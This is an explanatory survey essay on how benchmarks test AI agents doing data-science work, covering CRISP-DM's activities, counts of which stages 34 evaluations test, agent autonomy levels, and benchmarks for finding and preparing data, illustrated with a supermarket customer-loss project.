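# Evaluating AI agents for data science: which stages of the work are tested, how artificial the tests are, and how to test people and agents together

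## What data-science work consists of and how a benchmark tests it

Data science is the work of handling and analysing data to help people make decisions in business, science or government. It draws on statistics, machine learning and database engineering, but much of the work is neither mathematics nor programming. Somebody has to find out what the client wants to know, judge whether the available records are enough to answer it, and explain the result to people who took no part in the analysis.

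Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text and code, now do a growing part of this work. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well they do it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, which lets people compare different systems on the same tasks. A high score is evidence of skill at data science only to the extent that the tasks resemble the work, and judging how closely they do requires a description of the work.

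Suppose a supermarket chain notices that it is losing loyalty-card customers, and the marketing director asks a data scientist why.

### Assistants, agents and autonomy

*Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) distinguishes assistants from agents by who decides the sequence of steps. An assistant is a language model that answers one request at a time while a person decides what to do next. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run code, and chooses each step itself after looking at the result of the previous one.

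Between a person who decides everything and a person who decides nothing there are degrees. For the supermarket project, four arrangements cover most of the range:

- The data scientist sets each step. She asks for code that counts the customers with no purchase in ninety days, runs it herself and decides what to ask for next. This is the assistant.
- The data scientist approves each step. An agent proposes to merge duplicate cards and waits for her answer before going on.
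- The data scientist reviews only the end. The agent hands over a finished analysis, and she accepts it or sends it back.
- The data scientist is absent. The agent goes from question to result and nobody intervenes.

The last three correspond to a setting in AutoGen, a software framework for building agents, that lets developers choose whether an agent consults a person always, at termination or never. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, read the source code of ten AutoGen applications and rated seven of them in the "never" category. They also noted that any such scale is difficult to apply, because an agent's autonomy may depend on what kind of action the person is approving. An agent that needs approval after every mouse click is not obviously less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. Similarly, an agent might ask the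 data scientist before opening each file but make the most consequential decision, what counts as "leaving", on its own.

Autonomy is also distinct from ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision, since developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. The paper defines five levels by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer) and illustrates them with the same agent handling the same research request. An operator picks the datasets while the agent suggests code, whereas an observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

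One scale made for data work mixes an agent's ability with how much supervision it has. In *Data Agents*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) complain that vendors and researchers use "data agent" for anything from a chatbot that writes database queries to a supposed "AI data scientist", and they propose six levels, L0 to L5. An L1 system answers prompts, an L2 system uses tools within a sequence of steps that a person designed, and an L3 system designs the sequence itself under supervision. L5, however, requires the system to invent new methods, which is a matter of ability rather than supervision. Feng and colleagues separate the two, which is more useful for evaluation because the same agent can score differently with a person available than without one.

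### Sixteen activities

The best-known description of a data project is CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining. DaimlerChrysler, the software company SPSS and the computer company NCR conceived it in 1996, and the European Union partly funded its development. *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000), the guide to the process, divides a project into six phases, from understanding the business to putting the result to use. According to the guide, the sequence "is not rigid" and moving back and forth is always necessary, though people often wrongly describe CRISP-DM as a straight line.

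Much of its value comes from separating a business goal from a technical one. In the guide, "Increase catalog sales to existing customers" is a business goal, and predicting how many items a customer will buy, given past purchases, demographic information and price, is a technical goal that might serve it. An analyst who skips the business goal risks "producing the right answers to the wrong questions".

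Martínez-Plumed, Contreras-Ochando and colleagues (2019) argue in *CRISP-DM Twenty Years Later* that CRISP-DM assumes a fairly clear goal and data that somebody has already collected. They compare it to mining where people already know there is ore, and much of modern data science to prospecting. The criticism about data is slightly too strong, since the CRISP-DM guide does include a task of acquiring data, although the guide means gaining access to listed resources, not installing sensors or running a survey. They add six exploratory activities and four data-management activities to CRISP-DM's six goal-directed ones.

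| Group | Activity | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed (CRISP-DM) | Business understanding | Finding out what the client wants to achieve and turning it into a data problem with a plan |
| | Data understanding | Getting to know the data, checking its quality and noticing first patterns |
| | Data preparation | Selecting, cleaning and transforming raw data into the dataset for analysis |
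| | Modelling | Choosing models, fitting them and tuning their settings |
| | Evaluation | Checking that the model serves the business objectives and that the work has overlooked nothing important |
| | Deployment | Putting the result to use, as a report or as part of a running system |
| Exploratory | Goal exploration | Looking for business goals that data could help to achieve |
| | Data source exploration | Looking for new and valuable sources of data |
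| | Data value exploration | Working out what value the data might yield |
| | Result exploration | Relating the results back to the business goals |
| | Narrative exploration | Drawing stories, in words or pictures, out of the data |
| | Product exploration | Looking for ways to turn that value into a service or an app |
| Data management | Data acquisition | Obtaining or creating data, for example with sensors or apps |
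| | Data simulation | Simulating a system to produce data and to ask "what if" questions |
| | Data architecting | Designing how the data is laid out and integrating different sources |
| | Data release | Making data available through databases, interfaces or visualisations |

In the table, "evaluation" means only the check, after modelling, of whether an accurate model helps the client. Measuring the model's accuracy is part of modelling.

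The sixteen activities have no fixed order. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call a project's path through them a trajectory. It can skip activities, return to one several times, or fork when people work in parallel. The researchers tested the list on 51 big-data projects gathered by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and found no missing activities. Nearly half of the projects fell under data management alone. That share probably reflects a collection chosen for its large datasets, and the people who drew up the list also sorted the projects, so the test is better evidence that the list is broad than that it separates the activities clearly.

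### The supermarket project, from question to result

In the marketing director's question, "leaving" could mean returning a card, going ninety days without a purchase or spending less. The data scientist has to agree with him on which of these matters and what the chain could do about it (business understanding). She then looks at the card transactions and finds an odd dip in March. People had shopped as usual, but a fault at the tills in one region had stopped their cards from being recorded (data understanding).

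The transactions show which customers stopped coming but not why. She looks for other sources and finds a log of complaints and a list of the stores' opening hours (data source exploration). Neither contains the customers' own reasons, so she has to survey people who have left (data acquisition). She designs a database that links cards, complaints, stores and survey replies (data architecting), then merges duplicate cards, repairs the March records and builds a table with one row per customer (data preparation). A quick comparison suggests that the opening hours distinguish customers who left from those who stayed better than the complaints do, and so are worth more of her time (data value exploration).

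Now she fits a model that predicts which customers will leave in the next three months (modelling). It is accurate, but most of the customers it flags have effectively already left, so the director's vouchers would arrive too late (evaluation). She goes back to the preparation step and rebuilds the table using only information available before each customer's decline.

The second model's results point to stores that cut their evening hours. She takes this to the director (result exploration), and together they arrive at a new question, whether the chain should stay open later (goal exploration). She simulates a return to the old hours to estimate how many customers would stay (data simulation). She builds the board presentation around a shift worker who can no longer shop there after work (narrative exploration). The chain starts sending store managers a weekly list of customers at risk of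 leaving (deployment), gives regional offices a dashboard (data release), and considers an app that would let customers vote on opening hours (product exploration).

Testing an agent on all of this would be difficult. Business understanding, goal exploration, result exploration and evaluation need a client or a stand-in, because part of the answer depends on what the director thinks, and that changes as he learns more. Product exploration needs the eventual customers too. Data acquisition needs information that nobody has collected yet, and an agent in a closed test cannot survey shoppers. Simulation also needs new data, which a computer can generate, but it is hard to know whether the simulated shoppers behave like real ones.

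Fewer data-science activities have a single checkable answer than it might seem. Counting the customers who made no purchase in ninety days has one, as do many small steps in data understanding, preparation and architecting. But if the count is 31,000 at ninety days and 18,000 at a hundred and eighty, the correct figure depends on which definition somebody has chosen. When a benchmark question has a single right answer, its author has therefore already done the business understanding. Modelling has no single right answer, but any model can be scored once the author has picked a measure and set aside some records for testing. Narrative exploration has neither a right answer nor an agreed measure.

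*Automating Data Science* (De Bie, De Raedt and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar argument about automation. It places data-science work on two axes, how open-ended it is and how much it depends on the context of the particular field. Work that is low on both, such as building a predictive model for a fixed target, is the easiest to automate. Exploring data is high on both and is the hardest. The paper cites Auto-sklearn, a program that selects and tunes models automatically, which had beaten human experts in a 2015–2016 competition. Automation had been less successful in data engineering, which often takes an estimated 80% of the effort in a project. These examples predate the widespread use of language-model agents, but the reasoning has lasted better. It also applies to testing, because a precisely stated objective makes work easier to automate and the result easier to score.

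### The parts of a benchmark

Luo and colleagues write a data agent as a function, 𝒜: (T, D, E, M) → O. The agent 𝒜 receives a task T, data D and an environment E (the databases, code interpreters and other tools it can use), and it uses one or more language models M to produce an output O. A benchmark fixes T, D and E and adds a scorer that turns O into a number. Some benchmarks also include a user who answers the agent's questions. The headline score is usually an average over tasks, so it depends heavily on the mix of tasks. On a benchmark with ninety questions on data preparation and ten on interpretation, an agent could score 90% while getting every interpretation question wrong.

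InfiAgent-DABench, one of the benchmarks that Testini and colleagues describe, shows the parts in a simple form. It has 257 questions about data files taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. In one, the task is to decide whether wealth per person and life expectancy have a linear relationship in a file of national happiness rankings. The question specifies that the agent should fit a linear regression and which statistic it should use. The data is that file, the environment runs code, no user takes part, and the scorer gives credit only when every part of the answer exactly matches the stored one.

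Each part can be artificial, in the sense that it replaces something in real work with a cheaper or more controllable substitute. That is not a fault in itself, since two agents have to face the same conditions before anyone can compare them. In the supermarket project the substitutes might be these:

- The task could be a written question that already defines "leaving", in place of a director's vague worry.
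- The data could be one tidy file with a column marking who left, where the real records are spread over several systems, keep changing and contain the March fault.
- The environment could be an isolated computer with the right software installed and every file open to the agent, with no access permissions to request and no live database to damage.
- The user could be missing, or could be a second language model that plays the director from a script and knows from the start what he wants.
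- The scorer could compare the output with a reference answer, which is a stored solution, or ask another language model for a mark, while the chain would care whether fewer customers left.

De Bie and colleagues describe the difference in that last item as one between "internal" evaluation, done in the lab with the aim of maximising some measure on held-out data, and "external" validation against real-world goals. If the data and the chosen measure fit those goals badly, a model can do better in internal evaluation without doing better in external validation.

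## How coverage of the stages is counted and what the counts show

The sixteen activities make it possible to check how much of data science the existing benchmarks test. Testini and colleagues did this for 34 evaluations, 15 of assistants and 19 of agents. They compared each evaluation with the list and gave every activity one of three marks:

- A double tick for an activity that the benchmark scores directly (a graded activity).
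- A single tick for an activity that an agent has to do in order to succeed, but that gets no score of its own (a required activity).
- A dash for an activity that plays no part in the tasks.

Suppose a benchmark gave an agent the supermarket's raw card records and scored only how accurately its model predicted which customers would leave. Modelling would be graded. Data preparation would be required, because the records need merging and repair, but an agent that did it carelessly would lose marks only if its predictions got worse. Narrative exploration would be absent.

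Dividing the number of graded activities by sixteen gives a benchmark's coverage:

coverage = graded activities ÷ 16

For a group of benchmarks, an activity counts if at least one of them grades it.

Three benchmarks from the survey illustrate the range. RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning engineering problems. InsightBench gives agents a business table and a loosely worded goal, and has them look for findings planted in the data. DSEval consists of chains of problems, and each problem in a chain is about a different stage of the work.

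| Benchmark | Graded activities | Required activities | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Modelling | None | 1/16 (6%) |
| InsightBench | Deployment, result exploration, narrative exploration | Eight, including business understanding, data preparation and modelling | 3/16 (19%) |
| DSEval | Data understanding, data preparation, modelling, deployment, narrative exploration | Business understanding | 5/16 (31%) |

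InsightBench has lower coverage than DSEval even though its tasks involve eleven activities and DSEval's involve six. The formula gives higher coverage to benchmarks that score each step, so a benchmark that scores only the end of a long task looks narrow.

The reason for counting this way is that an agent's overall score doesn't show which stage of the work went wrong. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that AgentPoirot, the agent published with InsightBench, recovered about 60% of the planted findings when the goal was well specified and about 40% when it was vague. Understanding the goal therefore affects the score, but a low score could equally come from a badly prepared table or a poorly written conclusion.

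Deciding that an activity is required also means assuming something about how an agent works. A person usually explores a dataset by drawing charts, but Testini and colleagues point out that a language model might read a large table directly.

### What the 34 evaluations test

For each activity, the table below counts the evaluations that grade or require it, so the counts are a generous estimate of what the evaluations test.

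| Activity | Group | Assistants (of 15) | Agents (of 19) | Total (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data understanding | Goal-directed | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Data preparation | Goal-directed | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Modelling | Goal-directed | 6 | 17 | 23 |
| Data value exploration | Exploratory | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Deployment | Goal-directed | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Narrative exploration | Exploratory | 3 | 10 | 13 |
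| Evaluation | Goal-directed | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Goal exploration | Exploratory | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Data architecting | Data management | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Business understanding | Goal-directed | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Data source exploration | Exploratory | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Result exploration | Exploratory | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Data release | Data management | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Data simulation | Data management | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Data acquisition | Data management | 0 | 0 | 0 |
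| Product exploration | Exploratory | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Data understanding, data preparation and modelling account for 77 of the 160 ticks, while the four data-management activities together have 11. Data acquisition and product exploration have none. No benchmark covers all sixteen activities. InsightBench covers the most, with eleven, and DiscoveryBench, which uses questions from published science, covers ten. Agent evaluations cover an average of 5.4 activities, compared with 3.8 for assistant evaluations.

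Business understanding is covered less well than its four ticks suggest, because none of the four benchmarks scores it separately. The closest to doing so is an evaluation of GPT-4 as a data analyst. Human judges rated, among other things, whether its written insights fitted the business question, but the question was supplied to GPT-4.

The seven ticks for data architecting are also weak evidence of coverage. Six belong to the Spider family of benchmarks, in which a system translates questions into database queries, and two of those six contain the same 547 questions on different database software. Writing a query is a small part of data architecting, and it doesn't show that an agent can design a database, which the supermarket's data scientist had to do.

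Some other ticks and dashes are also debatable. CERT, a set of coding problems about two Python libraries, has a tick for data source exploration, though solving the problems does not seem to involve looking for a new source. CSR-Bench, in which agents install and run research code, has a dash for data acquisition, although Testini and colleagues list "data and model acquisition" among its usual steps. The dash is reasonable if acquisition means obtaining data that nobody has yet collected, as in the survey of departed customers, but a more lenient reader would have put one tick in that empty column. For Tapilot-Crossing, a benchmark of conversations about data analysis, the survey's text mentions data value exploration and result exploration, but its table has dashes for both. If two people marked the benchmarks independently, their rate of agreement would show how much these ambiguities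 matter. They are unlikely to change the main result, since the difference between 30 evaluations and none is far larger than a few disputed ticks.

Testini and colleagues give two reasons for the gaps. Exploratory work is hard to score because it has no fixed answer, and activities such as business understanding, goal exploration, data acquisition and simulation require complicated interaction with the world. Both difficulties came up in the supermarket project.

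These reasons explain the shortage of data-management tests less well, because a program could easily check whether a new database links every complaint to the right card, without a client present. The source of the tasks is a more likely cause. Many of the 34 evaluations take their tasks from Kaggle, a website for modelling competitions, or from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. On both sites, somebody has usually already stated the problem, and on Kaggle they have usually supplied the data as well.

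Only four of the 34 evaluations involve a user. CoSQL uses recorded dialogues between people and a mock interface that an expert controlled, and some of its database questions are too ambiguous to answer without clarification. In BiasBenchmark, Tapilot-Crossing and IDA-Bench, a language model simulates the user. The other 30 evaluations do not test partial human involvement, such as a data scientist approving each step before the agent continues.

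The newest benchmarks in the survey date from May 2025, so the counts do not include later attempts to fill the gaps. *DSAgentBench*, for example, tests complete workflows across notebooks, terminals, browsers and databases.

### What developers build agents to do

The shortage of tests would matter less if agents did not attempt the untested work. Rahman and colleagues looked at the agents themselves. They searched for papers published between 2023 and 2025, found 587 candidates, and ended up with 45 systems after reading about 200 papers in full. Each system had to rely on a language model for its reasoning, work with structured data or code, and support at least one of six stages:

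- Business understanding and data acquisition
- Exploratory analysis and visualisation
- Feature engineering, which means creating new variables for a model, such as the number of days since a customer's last purchase
- Model building and selection
- Interpretation and explanation
- Deployment and monitoring

The researchers assigned each system to one or more stages according to its main function. Most systems concentrated on exploratory analysis, visualisation and modelling, and neglected business understanding, deployment and monitoring. Over 90% had no explicit mechanism for trust and safety, such as a check for biased predictions or a step where a person approves the output.

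This agrees with the benchmark counts about business understanding but seems to disagree about deployment, which 14 of the 34 evaluations involve. The disagreement is mostly because the two papers define deployment differently. Testini and colleagues follow CRISP-DM, which counts delivering a report to the client as a form of deployment, while Rahman and colleagues use the term for running a model in production and watching for signs that it has stopped working. The supermarket's agent could finish deployment under the CRISP-DM definition by writing up its results, but under the other definition somebody would still have to check in six months that the weekly list of customers at risk was accurate.

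Broad stages also make the mapping less informative about the neglected work. The first of the six stages includes both translating a client's aims into a data problem and extracting, cleaning and integrating data, so a system that only cleans tables could qualify for it without dealing with a client. So fewer systems probably help with business understanding than a count for the first stage would suggest. The boundaries between stages are also not entirely settled, since the paper's example of a fraud-detection project puts cleaning in the second stage.

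A system's place on this map shows what its developers meant it to do, not how well it does it. Many systems may attempt a stage and all do it poorly. The two surveys' results may also have a common cause, since developers tend to improve agents on existing benchmarks and benchmark designers tend to test what agents already attempt. An activity that both groups skip can therefore stay neglected for a long time.

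### Counting skills instead of stages

*AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measures a benchmark's breadth by how many skills its tasks need. It defines a skill as a recurring operation on data, such as handling missing values, which is much smaller than a stage.

To list the skills, the researchers collected 6,510 data-science solutions from Stack Overflow and had a language model break them into 29,602 short descriptions of steps. Many of these described the same operation in different words. The researchers grouped descriptions with similar meanings, had a language model split each group into distinct skills, merged the duplicates, and repeated the process until the list was manageable. After experts reviewed it, 433 skills remained. They fall into seven categories: handling file formats, preprocessing, manipulation, analysis, modelling, visualisation, and general skills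 such as managing software or writing database queries.

The benchmark has 344 tasks in 15 fields. Some come from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, where 30 specialists collected 600 tasks from their own work. Many of these repeated the same operations on different data, so the researchers selected 102 business tasks one at a time, always adding the task with the most skills not yet covered. Finding the best possible set of a given size is NP-hard, meaning no known fast method always succeeds, but a standard result guarantees that this greedy method covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many skills as the best set would.

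For the other 242 tasks, a language model received a public dataset and a sequence of skills that often occur together in real solutions. It wrote a workflow that used those skills, then a task that the workflow would solve. Experts corrected the tasks and wrote the reference solutions. The average task in the benchmark needs 23.5 skills, 6.4 data files and 114 lines of code.

By the same list, BLADE, an earlier benchmark of scientific data analysis, covers 51 skills and DataSciBench covers 281. AgenticDataBench covers all 433 because its researchers made the list and designed the tasks to cover it. Its business tasks alone cover 155, so almost two thirds of the skills appear only in tasks that a language model drafted. A benchmark can cover many skills without closely resembling a company's work.

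The choice of Stack Overflow also limits the list. People post programming problems there, rather than questions such as what a marketing director means by "leaving", so none of the seven categories contains business understanding, goal exploration or the collection of new data. Most of the 433 skills would fit inside data understanding, data preparation and modelling. A benchmark can therefore include every skill on the list and still miss most of the sixteen activities. The list adds detail within the activities that benchmarks already test most.

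Sun and colleagues tested three language models in each of four harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its code and manages its memory. The twelve combinations scored between 31.6% and 48.8%:

| Harness | Qwen3.5 | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smolagents | 47.1 | 43.8 | 46.7 | 45.9 |
| DA-Agent | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 | 45.1 |
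| Claude Code | 40.9 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 43.9 |
| Codex | 39.9 | 48.8 | 31.6 | 40.1 |

The developers of all three models have since released stronger ones, so these scores are a poor guide to how well the best agents perform now. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15 points lower in Codex than in Claude Code, often because it stopped before producing a solution. The paper concludes that general-purpose harnesses are more accurate than DA-Agent, the only one of the four harnesses made for data science. That is true when each harness runs its best model, but on the average of the three models, DA-Agent comes second and Codex last.

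Scores varied even more between fields than between harnesses. They ranged from 52.7% to 74.0% for monitoring loan risk and from 8.1% to 25.0% for real estate, where tasks combine several sources and complex measures.

The researchers then sorted the failures into ten types: seven for the skill categories, and three for running out of total steps or time, exceeding the time limit for one step, and failing to repair an error. Data analysis caused the largest share of failures, although it was not the category that agents used most. Agents typically made mistakes in validating data, summarising it and calculating statistics, and these mistakes could spread to later steps. Among individual skills, agents scored lowest on aligning and merging data, making histograms, and cleaning text. They did better at reading file formats and at general programming.

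Other failures were specific to a field. Agents often ran out of time on marketing tasks because they kept reloading files of about a gigabyte. On healthcare tasks, they could not read unusual file formats and failed to recover. But time was rarely the underlying problem, since fewer than 0.6% of all tasks hit the overall limits, and rerunning failed tasks with higher limits hardly improved the scores.

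The breakdown by skill relies on a language model to compare each agent's solution with the reference solution and judge which skills the agent misused. The model was shown the task's score and told to keep the skill scores consistent with it, so some agreement between the two was inevitable. Sun and colleagues nevertheless cite this agreement as support for the method. The breakdown is a reasonable guide to where to look for mistakes, but a stronger test would be to correct one faulty step, such as a merge, and see whether the rest of the task then succeeds.

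### What a tick leaves out

Coverage gives every activity the same weight, even though some take much longer than others. Suppose the supermarket project takes 100 working days, of which data preparation takes 40 and modelling 10. A benchmark that grades only preparation and one that grades only modelling both have a coverage of 1/16. If activities were weighted by time, the figures would be 40% and 10%. Weighting by time would be a better measure of how much labour an agent could save, and the difference could be large, as suggested by an old estimate, cited by De Bie and colleagues, that data engineering takes 80% of a project's effort. It would be a worse measure of importance, because agreeing on what "leaving" means might take one afternoon but determine whether the rest of the work is useful.

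A tick also doesn't show how hard a test is. HardML, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions, is probably not a more thorough test of a data scientist than RE-Bench, but it has ticks for five activities, including narrative exploration. RE-Bench has one, for open-ended engineering problems in which an agent has to improve working code.

The same activity can be easy or difficult depending on the data. *KramaBench* (2025) tested commercial research agents on questions that draw on collections of files. The agents did reasonably well when they were given a few input files directly, but their results got worse as the datasets grew. An agent that understands one tidy table may not be able to make sense of the supermarket's many systems, yet a test of either would count as covering data understanding.

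Some ticks may even mark work that the agent never does. *DSGym*, which presents a framework for testing and training data-science agents, reports that models could solve a substantial share of the tasks in current benchmarks without using the data. For example, a model may be able to guess from general knowledge that richer countries have longer life expectancy, so a correct answer is not evidence that it opened the file.

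Finally, good scores on separate activities do not guarantee a good project. Suppose a project needs five activities, an agent does each correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The agent scores 90% on average but completes the whole project without a mistake only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. Real mistakes are not independent. A later check may catch an early error, as when the data scientist noticed that her model flagged customers who had already left, or the error may go unnoticed and affect all the later work. A benchmark that supplies a correct starting point for each activity cannot measure either effect.

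METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, raises a related concern about software in its *Research Update* (2025). It argues that if models are much better at tasks that a program can score, then scores on those tasks will overstate how useful the models are, because people often give them work that no program can score. This might help to explain a mismatch in METR's own results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do software tasks that take a person about an hour, yet AI tools slowed developers down in a trial that included many tasks of that length. METR offered this as a hypothesis, and the model is now old, but the same concern applies to data science, where the most tested activities are also among the easiest to score. Checking it would require testing whether agents that score well on single activities also score well on whole projects that include them.

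## Tests of finding, preparing and governing data

The supermarket's data scientist had to find out that the log of complaints existed before she could use it. Few benchmarks test whether an agent can discover the data it needs. *CODA-BENCH* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 earlier benchmarks, eight of them in data science, and listed none that included data the task did not need. Twelve of the 14 supplied ten files or fewer.

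There are practical reasons for leaving out the search. A question is more likely to have one right answer if its author picks the file. It is also hard to produce irrelevant files that make the search difficult, because agents can easily ignore random ones and collecting hundreds of related ones by hand takes too long.

But searching a small, clean collection is trivial. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) presents a system that chooses tables for a question. On the small databases of BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, the system scored 95.8% on F1, which penalises both missing and unnecessary tables.

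### Finding the right files

Zhang and colleagues took the irrelevant files for CoDA-Bench from Kaggle, where people publish datasets and notebooks (documents that combine code with its results). Datasets that are used together in many notebooks are probably about similar things, so the researchers linked 21,122 datasets on this basis, divided the network into communities and kept 31 of them. For each task, the agent gets a whole community, averaging 980 files, and a question such as which five genres are the most common among TV shows. It isn't told which files it needs, and the average task needs only 1.3 of them.

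The researchers built each of the 1,009 questions from a result in a notebook. They traced the files and calculations behind the result and had a language model write a question with that result as the answer. If too many other models could solve the question, a language model made it harder, and people checked that the final version was solvable. The scores may therefore underestimate how often agents would succeed on ordinary questions about the same files.

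CoDA-Bench has two measures:

- Discovery accuracy is the share of tasks in which the agent's solution uses exactly the required files.
- Execution accuracy is the share of tasks in which the final answer is right.

The results below are percentages. The hard tasks are 119 that need at least two files and more than 30 lines of code.

| Harness | Model | Discovery accuracy | Execution accuracy | Execution accuracy, hard tasks |
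|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5.5 | 83.0 | 61.1 | 49.6 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.5 | 74.9 | 60.3 | 47.9 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.9 | 53.8 | 42.9 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.3 | 51.9 | 45.4 |
| OpenHands | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.9 | 49.0 | 36.1 |
| OpenHands | Kimi-K2.6 | 71.5 | 43.8 | 37.0 |

Finding the right files was often not enough to answer correctly. Kimi-K2.6 used the right files in 71.5% of tasks but answered only 43.8% correctly, so at least 27.7% of tasks combined the right files with a wrong answer. An agent that answers correctly from a duplicate copy of a file would still fail the test of finding the right files.

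Finding the right files still accounts for much of the difficulty. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 in OpenHands exactly which files to use, its score on the hard tasks rose from 44.5% to 68.9%. Some of that gain may come from learning how many files to combine, which helps with the analysis as well as the search. The researchers also classified 200 sampled failures by hand. Failing to find the data caused 33% of GPT-5.5's failures and 41% of Kimi-K2.6's, while faulty analysis code caused 44% and 35%, respectively.

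Large files were a separate problem. GPT-5.5 scored close to zero in several communities with more than eight gigabytes of data. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that having files that resemble the right one matters more than how many files there are. Their evidence is that accuracy was more closely related to the proportion of relevant files than to the total. This is weak evidence, because most tasks need only one or two files, so the proportion depends heavily on the total.

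An agent in CoDA-Bench starts each search with no knowledge of the data, unlike an employee who has worked with the same data for years. *UrbanDS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives its system some of that familiarity by having an agent examine every dataset once, before any question arrives, and record what it contains and how it connects to the others. The system beat other agents by over 10% on CoDA-Bench and on the researchers' own test, which uses 94 datasets about ten Chinese cities. A company with a good data catalogue might therefore get better results than CoDA-Bench suggests.

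*KramaBench* has fewer tasks (104), but people wrote them by hand from scientific papers, financial reports and similar documents. In one task, a legal expert is investigating fraud reported in 2024, and the agent has to find the relevant sources among 136 files, extract and clean the figures, and calculate the answer. For each task, two people who had not designed it rebuilt the solution to check it. The scorer gives partial credit for some answers, such as a numerical prediction close to the reference answer.

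KramaBench gives the agent the relevant files in only one of its two settings, though Zhang and colleagues include it among the benchmarks that supply them. In the other setting, the agent has to search all the files for its field, from 5 files in archaeology to 1,556 in astronomy.

Scores on KramaBench have risen quickly. The first version of the *KramaBench* paper, in June 2025, reported a best overall score of 22%, and the conference version reported 55%. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, tested seven systems in September 2026, including their own, RADAR. The table compares five of them, all running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the human experts from the KramaBench study.

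| System | All files (%) | Right files supplied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 76.8 | – |
| RADAR | 72.3 | 74.7 |
| smolagents Deep Research | 53.2 | 54.5 |
| DS-STAR | 48.4 | 58.0 |
| DA-Agent | 46.7 | 51.1 |
| AutoGen | 37.2 | 52.2 |

With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, RADAR scored 73.8%, behind the experts by the equivalent of about three tasks. The experts got every biomedical task right and RADAR got two thirds of them right, but RADAR did better on wildfires. There are only nine biomedical tasks, so each one changes the score in that field by 11 points.

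Giving RADAR the right files raised its KramaBench score by only 2.4 points, far less than GPT-5.5 gained on CoDA-Bench's hard tasks. This may be because several KramaBench fields have few files to search. RADAR may also be better at searching than some of the other systems, since AutoGen gained 15 points from the same help.

RADAR records the data behind each operation and rejects an operation that conflicts with it. For example, it would reject a search for "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada". This is meant to prevent silent errors, in which the code runs and returns a plausible but wrong result. Yan and colleagues found that 405 of 580 runs in which DS-STAR scored zero on KramaBench and two other benchmarks ended in silent errors. RADAR made 289 silent errors on the same tasks.

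The improvement was uneven. Errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%, but errors in choosing the data or the scope of the analysis fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Software can more easily check whether a value occurs in a column than whether the agent has chosen the right years.

Another way to catch a badly chosen source is to score where the answer came from (its provenance) as well as the answer itself. *LAKEQA*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, scores both and requires agents to find the relevant data themselves.

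### Preparing data from an ambiguous request

After finding the right tables, an agent usually has to combine and clean them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrepBench*, test this with 306 tasks from Preppin' Data, a weekly series of exercises for users of Tableau Prep, a commercial data-preparation program. The tasks take 3 to 18 steps, and nearly half need more than 100 lines of Python. The benchmark tests three skills:

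- Asking about ambiguities in the request.
- Writing code that prepares the data.
- Translating the code into a workflow, which is a diagram of the steps that people can check without reading code.

Xu and colleagues illustrate these skills with conference registrations. The agent receives one table for the main conference and another for its workshops. Their column names differ (the fee is "paid" in one and "amount" in the other), but the rows are as follows:

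| Table | Date | Name | Track | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 2024/02/14 | Jagadish | Res. | 200 |
| Main | 2024-2-16 | JAGADISH | Research | 250 |
| Main | 2024-03-02 | Alice Chen | Ind. | 170 |
| Main | 2024-5-10 | Henry Patel | Research | 240 |
| Main | 2024/05/18 | Maya Singh | Ind. | 190 |
| Workshop | Feb 15 2024 | Bob Li | Industry | 150 |
| Workshop | 2024-02-23 | David Kim | Industry | |
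| Workshop | 2024-02-28 | Grace Lee | Demo | 120 |
| Workshop | Jun 01 2024 | James Park | Demo | 130 |

The request is to merge the tables, standardise the dates, drop rows without a fee, and calculate the average fee for each track in each quarter. The agent renames the columns so that they match and stacks the two tables. It converts the dates to one format and changes "Res." to "Research" and "Ind." to "Industry". It then drops David Kim's row and works out which quarter each date falls in. The average fee for industry in the first quarter is 160, based on Alice Chen's 170 and Bob Li's 150.

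Jagadish registered twice, but this is not stated in the request. The average for research in the first quarter is 225 if the agent keeps both rows, 200 if it keeps only the earlier one and 250 if it keeps only the later one. The agent should therefore ask which to keep, and the intended answer is the later one. It also has to recognise that "Jagadish" and "JAGADISH" are the same person, or it will still get 225 even after asking.

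PrepBench runs the agent's code and compares the resulting table with a reference table, ignoring small differences in formatting. In this example, the agent's handling of Jagadish affects only one of the six averages, but getting that one wrong would fail the whole task. The comparison also misses some wrong rules. Keeping the row with the higher fee also gives 250, but it would give a different result if Jagadish's second registration had been cheaper.

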